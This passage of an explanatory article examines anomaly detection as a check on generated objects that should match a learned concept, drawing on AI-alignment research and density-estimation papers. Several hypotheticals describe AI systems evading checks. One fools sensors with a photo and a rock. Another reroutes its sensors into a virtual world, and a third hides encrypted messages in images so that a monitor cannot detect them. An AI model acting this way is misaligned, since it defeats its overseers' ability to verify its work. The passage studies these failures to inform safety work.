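# Anomaly detection as a check on generated objects that should resemble a learned concept

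## Why anomaly detection was proposed as a check on generated objects

Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that finds objects that do not resemble a body of reference data, such as a thief's payments among a cardholder's own. A detector learns from ordinary examples, gives each new object a score meant to rise with its strangeness, and flags the object if the score is too high. Most detectors check objects that come from outside, but a newer idea is to check the output of generative models, which are programs that produce new objects resembling their training examples. A generative model can produce an object that passes for an instance of a concept on every feature the model has learned but is wrong in some other respect, and a detector might catch the error.

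*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) raised the possibility of using anomaly detection to check generated objects. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and it lists eight open problems. It discusses anomaly detection in three sentences under the heading "Conservative Concepts". A conservative concept is a learned concept that stays close to its known examples but still admits new ones.

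### The screwdriver with the highest score

Suppose a system receives detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other things, and its operators then ask it to make a new screwdriver. They would like a fairly average one. The obvious method is to train a classifier, a program that takes in a scan and puts out a score for how confidently it counts the object as a screwdriver, and then to build whatever scores highest. Finding that object is a matter of repeated small steps. If f(x) is the score of object x, the search starts from some x, works out how the score would respond to a slight change in each of the numbers that describe x, and moves a little way uphill:

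x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this rule for any unit in a neural network, and warns that in general the rule can be expected to find only a local maximum.

The procedure does not keep the generated object x close to the real screwdrivers. The classifier only had to separate scans of screwdrivers from scans of other objects, and it could use any property that differs between the two groups. Taylor and colleagues attribute the problem to the negative examples. The non-screwdrivers in the training set might be spoons and hammers, but the negatives that matter during the search are edge cases, such as a screwdriver two millimetres long, and the training set probably contains none.

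When Google's engineers had an image classifier generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures came with a weightlifter's arm attached. Google Research's *Inceptionism* (2015) suggests that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that naive search towards a learned concept often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Applying random transformations to the image after each step makes the result look more like a natural image, with the concept's features exaggerated. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* recounts the best-known adversarial example, in which a classifier recognised a photograph of a panda with 57% confidence, then reported a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers added a tiny perturbation.

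The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point earlier, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observed that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care about one of those variables. This happens because variables trade off against each other. If the classifier's score doesn't depend on length, and short screwdrivers are cheaper, any pressure to save money will make the screwdrivers as short as possible.

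*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how a system with a modest target could still behave dangerously. Its example is a system that must keep widget production v at 15 and receives the reward −(v − 15)². The expected reward is −var(v) − (E(v) − 15)², so the system gains nothing from enormous output but still gains by reducing the variance of v towards zero. In an unpredictable world, that could mean taking control of suppliers and of people who might interfere. This concern applies to agents that act over time. A program that only produces a design has no production line to stabilise, so asking it for an average screwdriver does seem to help. However, it is hard to specify what "average" means across every property, including the ones nobody thought to list.

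### Drawing the concept narrowly

Taylor and colleagues argue that the system's concept of a screwdriver should be neither the simplest nor the smallest one that fits the data. A simple description includes the edge cases. The smallest concept covers exactly the 10,000 scanned examples, so a system using it would report that it cannot make any new screwdrivers, because it cannot copy an old one to the precision of the scan.

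Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the paper's four authors, uses numbers to show how rules that fit the same examples can differ in breadth. In *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, someone has a category in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples besides being odd. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and admits far less, while "primes between 3 and 19" is a little more complicated and narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible but useless for finding a fifth member. Narrower rules can also exclude real members, as the prime rule does with 9 and 15 if the person meant odd numbers. MIRI accepts such errors in a robot that makes sandwiches, which may refuse some good sandwiches as long as it never passes a toxic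 one.

Yudkowsky's other example is a burrito. Show a system five burritos and five other things, and ask for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. A learner looking for the simplest rule has no reason to add "and not poisonous" unless one of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. Suppose its trainers include one laced with botulinum toxin. The learner may still not exclude ricin, and if they add ricin, it may still not exclude radioactive iodine. The hope behind conservatism is to stop playing this game. The trainers show burritos that happen to be wholesome, and the learner stays close to them in all respects, poison included, without anyone having written the list of poisons. (Two burritos can look identical on camera and differ in this, so Yudkowsky wants the boundary drawn around the causes of the images.)

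A commenter on the entry asked whether this was just a classifier that avoids false positives, and another exchange there produced a formula that penalizes wrongly accepting an object a hundred times as heavily as wrongly rejecting one. Yudkowsky objected that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the interesting part is how. He seems right, because such a penalty acts only on the negatives in the training set. If the classifier already gets all of those right, the heavier penalty changes nothing, and the classifier accepts the tiny screwdriver as readily as before.

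Conservatism can also apply to how an object is made. A conservative way to make a burrito is to buy ingredients at a shop and cook them. If the system finds that an unusual method, such as assembly by nanomachine, is better in other ways, Yudkowsky suggests that it flag that step and show it to the user before using it. This is close to what an anomaly detector would do. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, distinguishes asking from refusing. A cooking robot, for example, might find the fridge nearly empty and a cat in the house. In one approach, the robot notices that it is unclear whether cats are food and consults a person. With a conservative concept of food, it assumes that they are not. A flag can be used in either approach, since the system can respond to it by consulting a person or by ruling the option out.

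Yudkowsky did not think that any of this was safe against strong optimisation. A search powerful enough to find the strangest burrito in the world can also find the strangest one inside the conservative boundary. He suggested treating an instance as exceptional if it is the *only* conservative one with some further property that the search was after. But he pointed out that any planned event is special in at least one way, namely that the system planned it.

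### Most probably a burrito

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *To me, the most natural way*, suggested that the whole apparatus might be unnecessary. Instead of learning one concept and narrowing it, a system could keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" could mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which may not be the most burrito-like thing. Suppose the learner gives half its weight to "the fresher the better" and half to "fresh, within reason". A normally fresh burrito satisfies both readings, while an abnormally fresh one scores higher on the first but fails the second. A system that maximises the chance of being right would therefore not make the abnormally fresh one.

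Yudkowsky replied that if the negative examples were stale and the positive ones fresh, a system might maximise the probability that its object was a burrito by making it fresher than any burrito has ever been. The mixture prevents that only if one of its hypotheses is that an object can be too fresh to be a burrito, and he did not find it obvious that it would include that hypothesis. He also imagined a system that learns to model the human judge and produces a weird object whose appearance makes the judge suddenly certain. But he left open the possibility that fitting many hypotheses well would turn out to be conservatism in practice.

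Three days later, Christiano (2016), in *It seems critical to distin*, distinguished between hoping that a system generalises "burrito" correctly from examples, which he felt hopeless about, and having a process that can actually be run to decide whether something is a burrito. He argued that a learner rewarded by such a process will learn "definitely a burrito" on its own if that concept is easy to learn, so nobody needs to build in conservatism. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof rating machine that could identify every poison. Christiano answered that a great deal depends on how strong the judge must be. If it need only be modestly stronger than the producer, then checking one object in a hundred makes it possible to give the judge fifty times the producer's resources. He thought a modestly stronger judge would probably be enough, but said he wasn't sure.

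An anomaly detector matters most where Christiano's judge is missing, because it needs only examples of good burritos, not someone who can recognise a bad one. However, good examples alone do not show which departures from them are harmful.

### Matching only the features that matter

The 2016 agenda finds problems with existing ways to get a sensible screwdriver. One could train the classifier on its own adversarial examples, but that requires correct labels for many weird objects, which people may find hard to judge. Taylor and colleagues also note that networks trained this way still have further adversarial examples. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a goal from watching someone pursue it. By default, it also learns a simple separation of good from bad, and maximising the inferred goal leads back to the edge cases.

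The third is the generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes objects, a critic tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves against the other. The agenda's objection is that the critic may be too good. If the system has no access to the exact shades of paint on the training screwdrivers, the critic can spot every forgery by its colour, and the generator can never fool it. MIRI describes the opposite failure, where the critic is weaker than the generator, which can then do very unhuman things to a picture as long as they are too subtle for the critic to notice. In both cases the critic can't distinguish differences that matter, such as a toxin, from those that don't, such as the shade of the paint.

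So the agenda proposes choosing the differences in advance. A function called a feature map reduces each screwdriver to its important features, and a generative model then makes new objects that resemble the examples on those features only. The feature map takes an object described by perhaps millions of numbers and returns a much shorter list. One way to learn a feature map is to train an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses the object into a short code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the object from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the code has to keep whatever is most useful for telling the training objects apart.

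Another part of the agenda gives an example of what a feature map can miss. A system is meant to put a sandwich in a room. Its designers choose a state G in which a sandwich is certainly there, and score any other state S by −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖², the negative squared distance between the two states after applying a feature map φ. Suppose the system puts a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. If φ records only the camera image and the weight, this state gets a nearly perfect score. The photograph and the rock together make a feature-matched object, meaning that its chosen features agree with the training data but it differs in other respects.

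Taylor and colleagues worried that autoencoders might accept "weird" things as matching the training data on the relevant features. They write that good anomaly detection "could perhaps ameliorate some of these concerns", and they recommend combining it with modern dimensionality reduction, probing where the combination fails, and looking for fixes. They do not say what the detector should examine. I would not expect it to help if it examines the same features as the generator, because an object generated to match the training data on those features will look normal to it. They also doubt whether "conservative concept" picks out a natural kind.

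Alex Turner later tried to build conservatism directly into training. In *Ambiguity detection* (2018) and its revision, *Open category classification*, a classifier may answer "unknown", and its training penalises wrong answers, complexity, and the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to any known class. "Cat" then has to be a small, simple region around the cats, and everything else defaults to "unknown". A commenter asked why an ordinary "none of the above" class would not be enough. Turner replied that such a class bounds "cat" only along the dimensions on which someone supplied counterexamples, and the commenter conceded that the simpler method did not handle adversarially chosen inputs.

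The obstacle is measuring the volume, because nobody can enumerate all possible images. Turner's most promising approach was to measure it among the short codes of an autoencoder. The post says this requires enough dimensions that unfamiliar inputs do not receive codes that known classes occupy, and a feature-matched object fails this condition. Turner presented the scheme as an untested proposal and suggested trying it on very small input spaces.

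### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes an anomaly score for each object and compares it with a threshold to reach a decision. The score can measure how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the object or how improbable the object is under a model of the training data, though low probability and oddness are not quite the same thing. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) describes a classifier that answers a query only if the query first passes a rejection rule. If the classifier's probabilities were perfect and the target accuracy were 1 − ε, the best rule would reject any query whose top answer had a probability below 1 − ε. This rule is little help when the probabilities are wrong, as with the classifier that gave "gibbon" a probability of 99%.

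Taylor derived a rule that relies on the training distribution instead, in *Conservative classifiers* (2016). Let p_train(x) be the probability of a point x in the training data, and p_test(x) the probability the system gives to meeting x next. Trusting the classifier at x has some unknown cost, whose average over the training data is at most 1, and aborting has a fixed cost. The policy that minimises the worst-case expected cost trusts the classifier with probability

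π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)}

for a suitable constant d. With d = 2, a point ten times as probable in use as in training gets the classifier's verdict one time in five.

If applied to generated objects, the rule would reject a good new screwdriver along with a bizarre one. When a search settles on a single design, p_test is close to 1 for that design, but any one exact design has a tiny probability under the training data. Taylor noticed a related problem with timestamps. Every new point is later than all the training points, so the system rejects almost everything. As with the paint problem, the check has to ignore some differences from the training data.

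Experiments often report two measures of a detector's quality. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary objects that the detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 5%, a workshop that makes 1,000 sound screwdrivers inspects about 50 of them unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold, the score above which an object is flagged, catches more anomalies but raises this rate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary object, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three ordinary objects score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairings, for an AUROC of about 0.83.

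AUROC measures how well a detector ranks randomly chosen examples. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may still score a few anomalies as perfectly ordinary, and a search only has to find one of them.

### Where odd objects come from

The value of a good AUROC therefore depends on how the odd objects came about. Some are natural outliers, which exist in the world but happened to be missing from the training data. MIRI gives the example of a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs and is then shown a wild cat. Nobody selected the wild cat to evade a detector, and it may well differ from the training data in many ways at once.

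An image model that draws a hand with six fingers has hallucinated, in the sense that it has produced a sample where the training data has almost no probability. The error is unintended, but the generator learned from the same data as the detector, and perhaps through similar features, so the detector may have trouble catching the generator's mistakes.

Other objects, such as the tiny screwdriver, the altered panda and the photograph with the rock, are selected for their score by a search or an adversary. A search that also takes the detector into account is an adaptive adversary, even if nobody intends harm. It treats the anomaly score as one more constraint to satisfy, and the remaining variables take whatever values the search favors. Taylor and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one system makes pictures of cats and hides messages in the lowest-order bits, which would be random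 in an ordinary picture. It encrypts the messages so that only a third party can read them. A second system, inspecting the pictures without the private key, has no effective way to tell the messages from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the first.

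## What counts as lying outside the training data

A detector needs a rule for what counts as outside the training data, and most rules use probability density. If p(x) is the density of the training distribution at an object x, the chance of drawing an object from a tiny region around x is p(x) times the region's volume.

The strictest rule counts x as outside the training data only if p(x) = 0, meaning the training distribution could never have produced it. A detector built on a learned density can't apply this rule, because deep density models spread some probability over every possible input, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The rule may also exclude nothing under the true distribution of real data, since even the slightest Gaussian noise in a collection of photographs gives every possible image a positive density.

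Detectors therefore use a threshold and treat x as outside if p(x) ≤ ε, a method Christopher Bishop described in 1994. The designer chooses ε so that, say, 95% of the training distribution lies inside. The inside region is called an upper level set, and is like the part of a hill above a contour line. The 95% figure alone does not determine the region. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the values between −1.96 and 1.96 hold 95% of the probability, but so do all the values below 1.64. Everything except the values between −0.063 and 0.063 also holds 95%, and choosing that region would make the most common values the anomalies. That choice is close to right in thousands of dimensions, although it looks absurd in one.

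### The most probable point

A colour image 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a distribution draws each number independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, with a standard deviation of 1 in suitable units. The density falls off with the distance r from the uniform grey image as exp(−r²/2), so the grey image has the highest density of all. But the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^(d−1), where d = 3,072. The probability of landing at distance r is therefore proportional to

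r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2),

which peaks at r = √(d−1), or about 55. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre, and they look like static. The density at the centre is about 10^667 times the density at that distance, yet no one would ever see a sample near the centre, because there is so little volume there.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a third rule to deal with this. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. An object lies in the typical set if

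|−log p(x) − H| ≤ δ

for some small δ. For the Gaussian the left side works out to ½|d − r²|. It is zero at a distance of √d and 1,536 at the centre, so the rule rejects the grey image for having too high a density. In practice Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the training objects and set δ from held-out ones. They can also test a batch of objects together by averaging −log p over the batch.

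The most probable screwdriver may not be an average one. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. When Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered such models towards images of high probability density in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, the models produced blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never returned images with densities that high, and blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density. In a discussion below Jessica Taylor's post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, someone suggested asking for burritos with low information content, which amounts to high probability. The reply was that such burritos would be small, cold and crystalline under almost any distribution, because most of the information in a burrito describes the thermal disorder of its atoms.

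The typicality rule can also fail, because it reduces each object to one number. In the Gaussian example, an object whose first coordinate is √3072 (about 55.4) and whose other coordinates are all zero has exactly the typical density, so it passes, even though it is 55 standard deviations out on that axis. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, their test can fail when the anomalies' typical set lies inside the model's.

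Real images also probably do not have a narrow typical set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent coordinates. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated the densities of 50,000 test photographs from the ImageNet collection, each reduced to 4,096 grey values. The highest density exceeded the lowest by a factor of about 10^14,000. A Gaussian with as many independent coordinates would give a factor of roughly 10^160. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds had high densities, and pictures full of fine texture had low ones. Both kinds appear in the collection because the low-density images occupy an enormously larger volume. A narrow δ would reject many ordinary photographs at both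 ends of the density range, while a δ wide enough to keep them would accept anything whose density falls within that range.

Guth and colleagues can't guarantee that their density estimates are accurate, but they found that two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly the same density to each image. The spread in density is therefore probably not caused by chance differences in one training run.

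### One object, several descriptions

Le Lan and Dinh argue that both density rules can fail even when the model of the training distribution is perfect, and that better estimation, through more data and better models, is therefore not enough to solve the problem.

Le Lan and Dinh start by distinguishing an object from its description. A photograph can be stored as a grid of pixel values or as an encrypted file, and if one can convert between the two without loss, they hold the same information about the thing photographed. A perfect classifier would give both the same label. Le Lan and Dinh apply the same standard to anomaly detection. Given unlimited data and computing capacity, a detector should reach the same verdict on an object whichever of these interchangeable descriptions it receives.

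Densities do not meet this standard. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of description, the density in the new description is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant, called the Jacobian, measures how much f stretches volume near x. The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice of measurement can affect density. Suppose a factory makes screwdrivers with square shafts of a fixed length. The side x of a shaft, as a fraction of the largest size, varies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so thick shafts are more common than thin ones. An inspector could also record the shaft's weight, which is proportional to x², or its stiffness in bending, which is proportional to x⁴. Any one of these figures determines the other two. For weight, z = x² and dz/dx = 2x, so the density is 2x/(2x) = 1 everywhere.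 For stiffness, z = x⁴ and dz/dx = 4x³, so the density is 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is highest for the thinnest shafts.

| What the inspector records | Density at side 0.2 | Density at side 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Weight, x² | 1 | 1 |
| Stiffness, x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.62 |

An inspector who flags the 5% of shafts with the lowest probability density will flag those with sides below 0.22 when using the records of side length, but those with sides above 0.97 when using the records of stiffness. The records of weight give no ranking. The factory and its screwdrivers are the same in each case, and the inspector knows all three densities exactly.

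Le Lan and Dinh prove that whenever the density is positive throughout a convex region, an invertible map can make the distribution uniform, as recording weight did for the shafts. The typicality rule fails there too, since every point has exactly the average log density. A different map can rank the objects by density in any order. Given a continuous positive score s(x), bounded away from zero, this map keeps every coordinate but the last and replaces the last with the integral of p/s along it. The Jacobian is then p/s, so the new density at each object is p ÷ (p/s) = s.

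Requiring a standard form does not rule out such tricks, even if an encoder is trained so that its codes follow a Gaussian and typicality is tested among the codes. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* describes this approach as an appealing way to extend the typicality test. But Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution unchanged. Their construction first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small disc that contains both points. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the centre and fades to zero at the disc's edge. Undoing the first step restores the original distribution, with the two points exchanged. Knowing that the codes follow a Gaussian therefore does not determine which objects belong near its middle.

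Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design a description to confuse a detector, though they warn that bad actors could use their construction to do so. They add that ordinary descriptions reflect many choices made for other reasons, such as how a camera responds to light or how software shrinks a picture. In a picture they built, about one pixel in a thousand is white and almost all the rest are near-black. The near-black pixels occupy a volume of colours a thousand times as large, so the two groups have the same density. A viewer would find the white pixels odd, but both density rules flag only a few dark grey ones.

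A more familiar change of description also has large effects. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted 20 small photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. This shifted the log density by 0.18 to 1.76 bits for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, depending on the image. In earlier research, one model's average scores for two image collections differed by only 1.07 bits, so the conversion could easily change which images a detector flags.

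### Fixing the description or choosing a background

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection depends on prior knowledge, which its users should state openly. An engineer who knows that faults show up as odd weights can choose weight as the description and use the density there. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) makes another such choice by measuring density among the inner activations of a pre-trained network. This assumes that distances among the activations reflect the differences that matter. Le Lan and Dinh warn that keeping only relevant, meaningful variables is not enough to justify a description, since one can stretch those variables too. For example, side, weight and stiffness are all meaningful, but each can be stretched.

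The other remedy is to compare two densities. Let q(x) be a background density, meaning a guess at how anomalies are distributed, and score each object by p(x)/q(x), flagging low values. Under a change of description both densities pick up the same Jacobian, which cancels:

p_Z(z)/q_Z(z) = (p_X(x)/|J|) / (q_X(x)/|J|) = p_X(x)/q_X(x).

Suppose the anomalous shafts have sides spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is q(x) = 1 and the ratio of ordinary to anomalous density is 2x. If the inspector records stiffness instead of side length, the anomalous density becomes 1/(4x³) and the ordinary density becomes 1/(2x²). The ratio is still 2x, so thin shafts are suspicious under either measurement.

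But if the anomalous shafts have evenly spread *stiffnesses*, the ratio is 1/(2x²) and the thick shafts are the suspicious ones. With a ratio, the result depends on the choice of background instead of the choice of description, and the choice of background is easier to see and argue about. Thresholding p(x) alone is the same as using a ratio with a uniform background, and which background counts as uniform depends on the description.

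Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain when a simple density threshold is optimal. If the training data have density p and anomalies have density q, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging objects with a high q(x)/p(x) catches the largest share of anomalies at every false-positive rate. When q is constant, this is the same as flagging objects with a low p(x). Järve and colleagues suspect that some description of the data always makes the anomalies uniform, but they leave the question open. Le Lan and Dinh's uniformising map would provide such a description, under their conditions, if it were applied to the anomalies instead of the training data, but that requires knowing how the anomalies are distributed.

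Researchers have tried several backgrounds, including the training data with added noise and the implicit probabilities of a file compressor. Each is a guess about what anomalies look like, and the way it is built can make the result depend again on how the data is described. Dauncey and colleagues give the example of replacing randomly chosen pixels with uniformly distributed values, where "uniform" depends on how colour is encoded.

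Dauncey and colleagues propose a score that avoids the Jacobian without needing a background distribution. The score is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters, which indicates how much a training step on x would change the model. The Jacobian depends on x and on how x is described, but not on the parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. They caution that this doesn't remove every built-in assumption, since the layout of the parameters can itself encode a notion of distance.

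For a generated object, the natural background q is the distribution of what the generator or search might produce. Taylor's rule for when to trust a classifier already has this form, since it compares the density in training with the density in use. Her post on positive examples uses a similar ratio to limit the expected harm from what a system makes. But a search that responds to the detector changes q whenever the detector changes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best test only against a fixed q, so its guarantee doesn't apply to such a search.

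### When the features match

So far, every change of description has kept all the information about an object. A feature map φ discards some of it. If a detector gives each object x the score g(φ(x)) for some function g, then any two objects a and b with φ(a) = φ(b) get the same score. This is true for every g, however much data was used to choose it, so it applies to density thresholds, typicality and ratios. If a is an ordinary screwdriver, the detector can't flag b without also flagging a. The possible remedies depend on where the difference between a and b lies.

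Often the data show how an object differs from the training set, but the feature map discards that information. Suppose each training object is described by two independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. An encoder that can keep only one number does best to keep the first, which accounts for 99% of the variance. For the object (0.2, 3), the encoder outputs 0.2, which is an ordinary value. But the discarded number is 3/0.1 = 30 standard deviations from the mean, so the object's density is lower than that of (0.2, 0) by a factor of e^450, or about 10^195. Any reasonable detector that reads both numbers will catch it.

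A simple autoencoder will also detect this object by its reconstruction error. The decoder turns the code 0.2 into (0.2, 0), which is 3 away from the object, while the error for ordinary objects is about 0.1. This works because a linear decoder with a one-number code can only produce points on a straight line, and training fits that line to the data.

A nonlinear decoder can produce a curve. Training pulls the curve onto the first axis for codes between about −4 and 4, where the training objects are, but doesn't constrain it at a code of 10, so the curve may bend upwards there and pass through (0.2, 3). Training doesn't constrain the encoder near (0.2, 3) either, so the encoder may map that point to the code 10. Such an autoencoder fits the training data exactly as well as the straight one and rebuilds the strange object at (0.2, 3) perfectly. Training need not produce this curve, but the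 training objective doesn't penalise it. This is one way an autoencoder can accept the "weird" objects that worried Taylor and colleagues.

The object's code would then be unusual, since no training object has a code near 10. A detector could therefore check both the code and the rebuilding error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines these two kinds of evidence, which is stronger than using either alone. If a strange object has the same code as an ordinary one, the decoder gives the same output for both, and the rebuilding error measures how far the strange object is from that output.

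A serious fault can be too small to notice in the total reconstruction error. Suppose a scan has a million numbers, and the autoencoder's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Across ordinary scans, the sum of the squared errors averages a million, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. An object that is off by 30 on a single number adds only 900. Checking each number separately would reveal this fault, but it would miss one spread thinly over a combination of numbers that nobody thought to check.

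### Adding more features

A detector that checks the features the generator ignored catches objects that differ on those features by accident, but a search that takes the detector into account can try to match them too. Suppose a smooth feature map reduces an image of 3,072 numbers to 512 features. Any image can then be changed slightly in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing the features, to a first approximation. Russell's point about unconstrained variables still applies, with the detector's features added to the constraints. Most of those directions may be harmless. Later sections discuss the experimental evidence on whether searches find the harmful ones.

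Taylor and colleagues work through a sequence of this kind with their sandwich. To distinguish it from the photograph and the rock, they suggest choosing features that help predict future observations. If the system moved the camera, the photograph would turn out to be flat paper, so a good predictor has to represent a real sandwich and a photograph of one differently. But the system could instead unplug its sensors and connect them to a virtual world it built. Every future observation would then be what a real sandwich would produce, so the new features would match as well.

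Taylor and colleagues next suggest using the system's past states. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it could still turn back and find that there is no sandwich, so its features at that moment should be far from those of the real-sandwich state. To match the real-sandwich features a moment later, they would have to change suddenly, which a feature map that can only change slowly would prevent. Taylor and colleagues think the idea is worth exploring but say it needs formalising and testing.

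Operators can stop adding features once the list includes everything that matters, because any object that matches the whole list is then the good screwdriver they wanted. But it is hard to know when the list is complete, and each irrelevant feature, such as the exact shade of paint, can make the detector reject more sound objects.

### Differences that nobody recorded

Some differences are absent from the data. Two burritos can produce identical photographs even if only one contains botulinum toxin. Since x is the same for both, no function of x can separate them, and neither a perfect density model nor a well-chosen background helps. The same is true of a 3D scan that records a screwdriver's shape but not whether its steel is brittle. Taylor and colleagues assume detailed scans in their simplest case, and note that incomplete observations reintroduce the problems of the sandwich example.

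A better detector can't fix this, but another measurement might, such as a chemical or bending test. Without one, the operators have to rely on how the object was made. The training burritos were free of toxin because of the way people cook, and a new burrito from the same kind of kitchen would probably be safe for the same reason. That reason doesn't apply to a burrito assembled to match the photographs.

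Sometimes the training data record a property but don't show how much it can vary. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in the food chain. All the training burritos come from that period, so the system learns their radioactivity as a feature of burritos. The excess has faded by the time the system has to make its own. Every burrito it could make in the ordinary way now has probability zero under what it has learned. The measure of unnaturalness is minus the logarithm of the probability that a learned burrito is one the system can make, so it is infinite.

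Suppose also that the training burritos came in tin foil, which sometimes got mixed into the food, so the system has learned that the metal content can vary. It could then fill a burrito with nanomachines that restore the expected radioactivity by filtering out some of the carbon-12. Allowing the system to make these burritos lowers the measured unnaturalness of its options. A commenter objected that these burritos would also be very unnatural, since none of the training burritos contained nanomachines. Armstrong agreed that they would be pretty unnatural and that he should perhaps have chosen a better example, but replied that the learned distribution rules out every normal burrito and does not rule out these. His general point is that when the training set is biased, an ordinary object looks wrong because it lacks the bias, but a deliberate search can find an object that reproduces the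 bias and passes.

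## What can be guaranteed, from examples alone and against chosen objects

A detector with well-chosen features still has to learn what is ordinary from a limited number of examples. If it does this by estimating a density, it may need an enormous number of them. With kernel density estimation, a standard method, the squared error falls as N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of examples and d is the number of features. Cutting this error tenfold takes about 18 times as many examples with one feature, and about 30 trillion times as many with 50.

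In practice, detectors often do well with far less data than that. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation, and Taylor and colleagues cited it in their agenda.

### Counting rare patterns

Many successful detectors estimate how often simple patterns occur, which is much easier than estimating a density. A pattern h is a property that an object either has or lacks, such as being shorter than 5 cm and heavier than 200 g. Let P(h) be the chance that a training object has the pattern, and U(h) the chance that an object from a reference distribution, usually uniform, has it. The detector flags an object if it has any pattern whose ratio P(h)/U(h) is at most a threshold τ. It divides by U(h) because a complicated pattern is rare among objects of any kind.

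The detector can only estimate P(h), by counting, so Siddiqui and colleagues allow it a tolerance ε and a small probability δ of failing altogether. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must flag every object that has a pattern with a ratio of τ or less, and pass every object whose patterns all have ratios above τ + ε. It may do either with the objects in between. For a finite list H of patterns, this takes

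N ≥ (2 / (ε² U_min²)) · ln(2|H| / δ)

examples, where U_min is the smallest U(h) on the list. The proof is short. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that any one estimated ratio is off by more than ε/2. Adding up that chance over all the patterns gives the formula.

Suppose a workshop records 30 yes-or-no features of each screwdriver and watches each feature and each pair of features, 465 patterns in all. A pair has a U of 1/4, so with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 the workshop needs about 7,900 examples. With 300 features there are 45,150 patterns, but the workshop still needs only about 11,500 examples. Making patterns longer has a much larger effect, because each added feature halves a pattern's U and so quadruples the number of examples needed.

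Siddiqui and colleagues tested the theory on three data sets with 9, 10 and 50 features. They took their patterns from Isolation Forest, a widely used detector that divides up the data with random threshold tests, and varied the number of training examples from 16 to 32,768. Performance levelled off at around 1,024 examples in every case, and having 50 features instead of 9 made little difference. On one data set, however, a scoring rule that averaged over patterns got steadily worse as the number of examples grew, and on another the simplest patterns beat more complex ones regardless of the amount of training data. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute both results to a mismatch between what is rare and what the benchmark's creators counted as an anomaly.

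The guarantee covers only the patterns on the list. If a feature-matched object has only common patterns from the list, the theorem guarantees that the detector will pass it.

### A limit on false alarms

Conformal p-values give a guarantee that holds for any anomaly score, including one from a neural network that nobody understands. A p-value is the chance that an ordinary object would look at least as strange as the one under test. The operators set aside n ordinary objects that played no part in training the detector, score them, and compare the new object with them:

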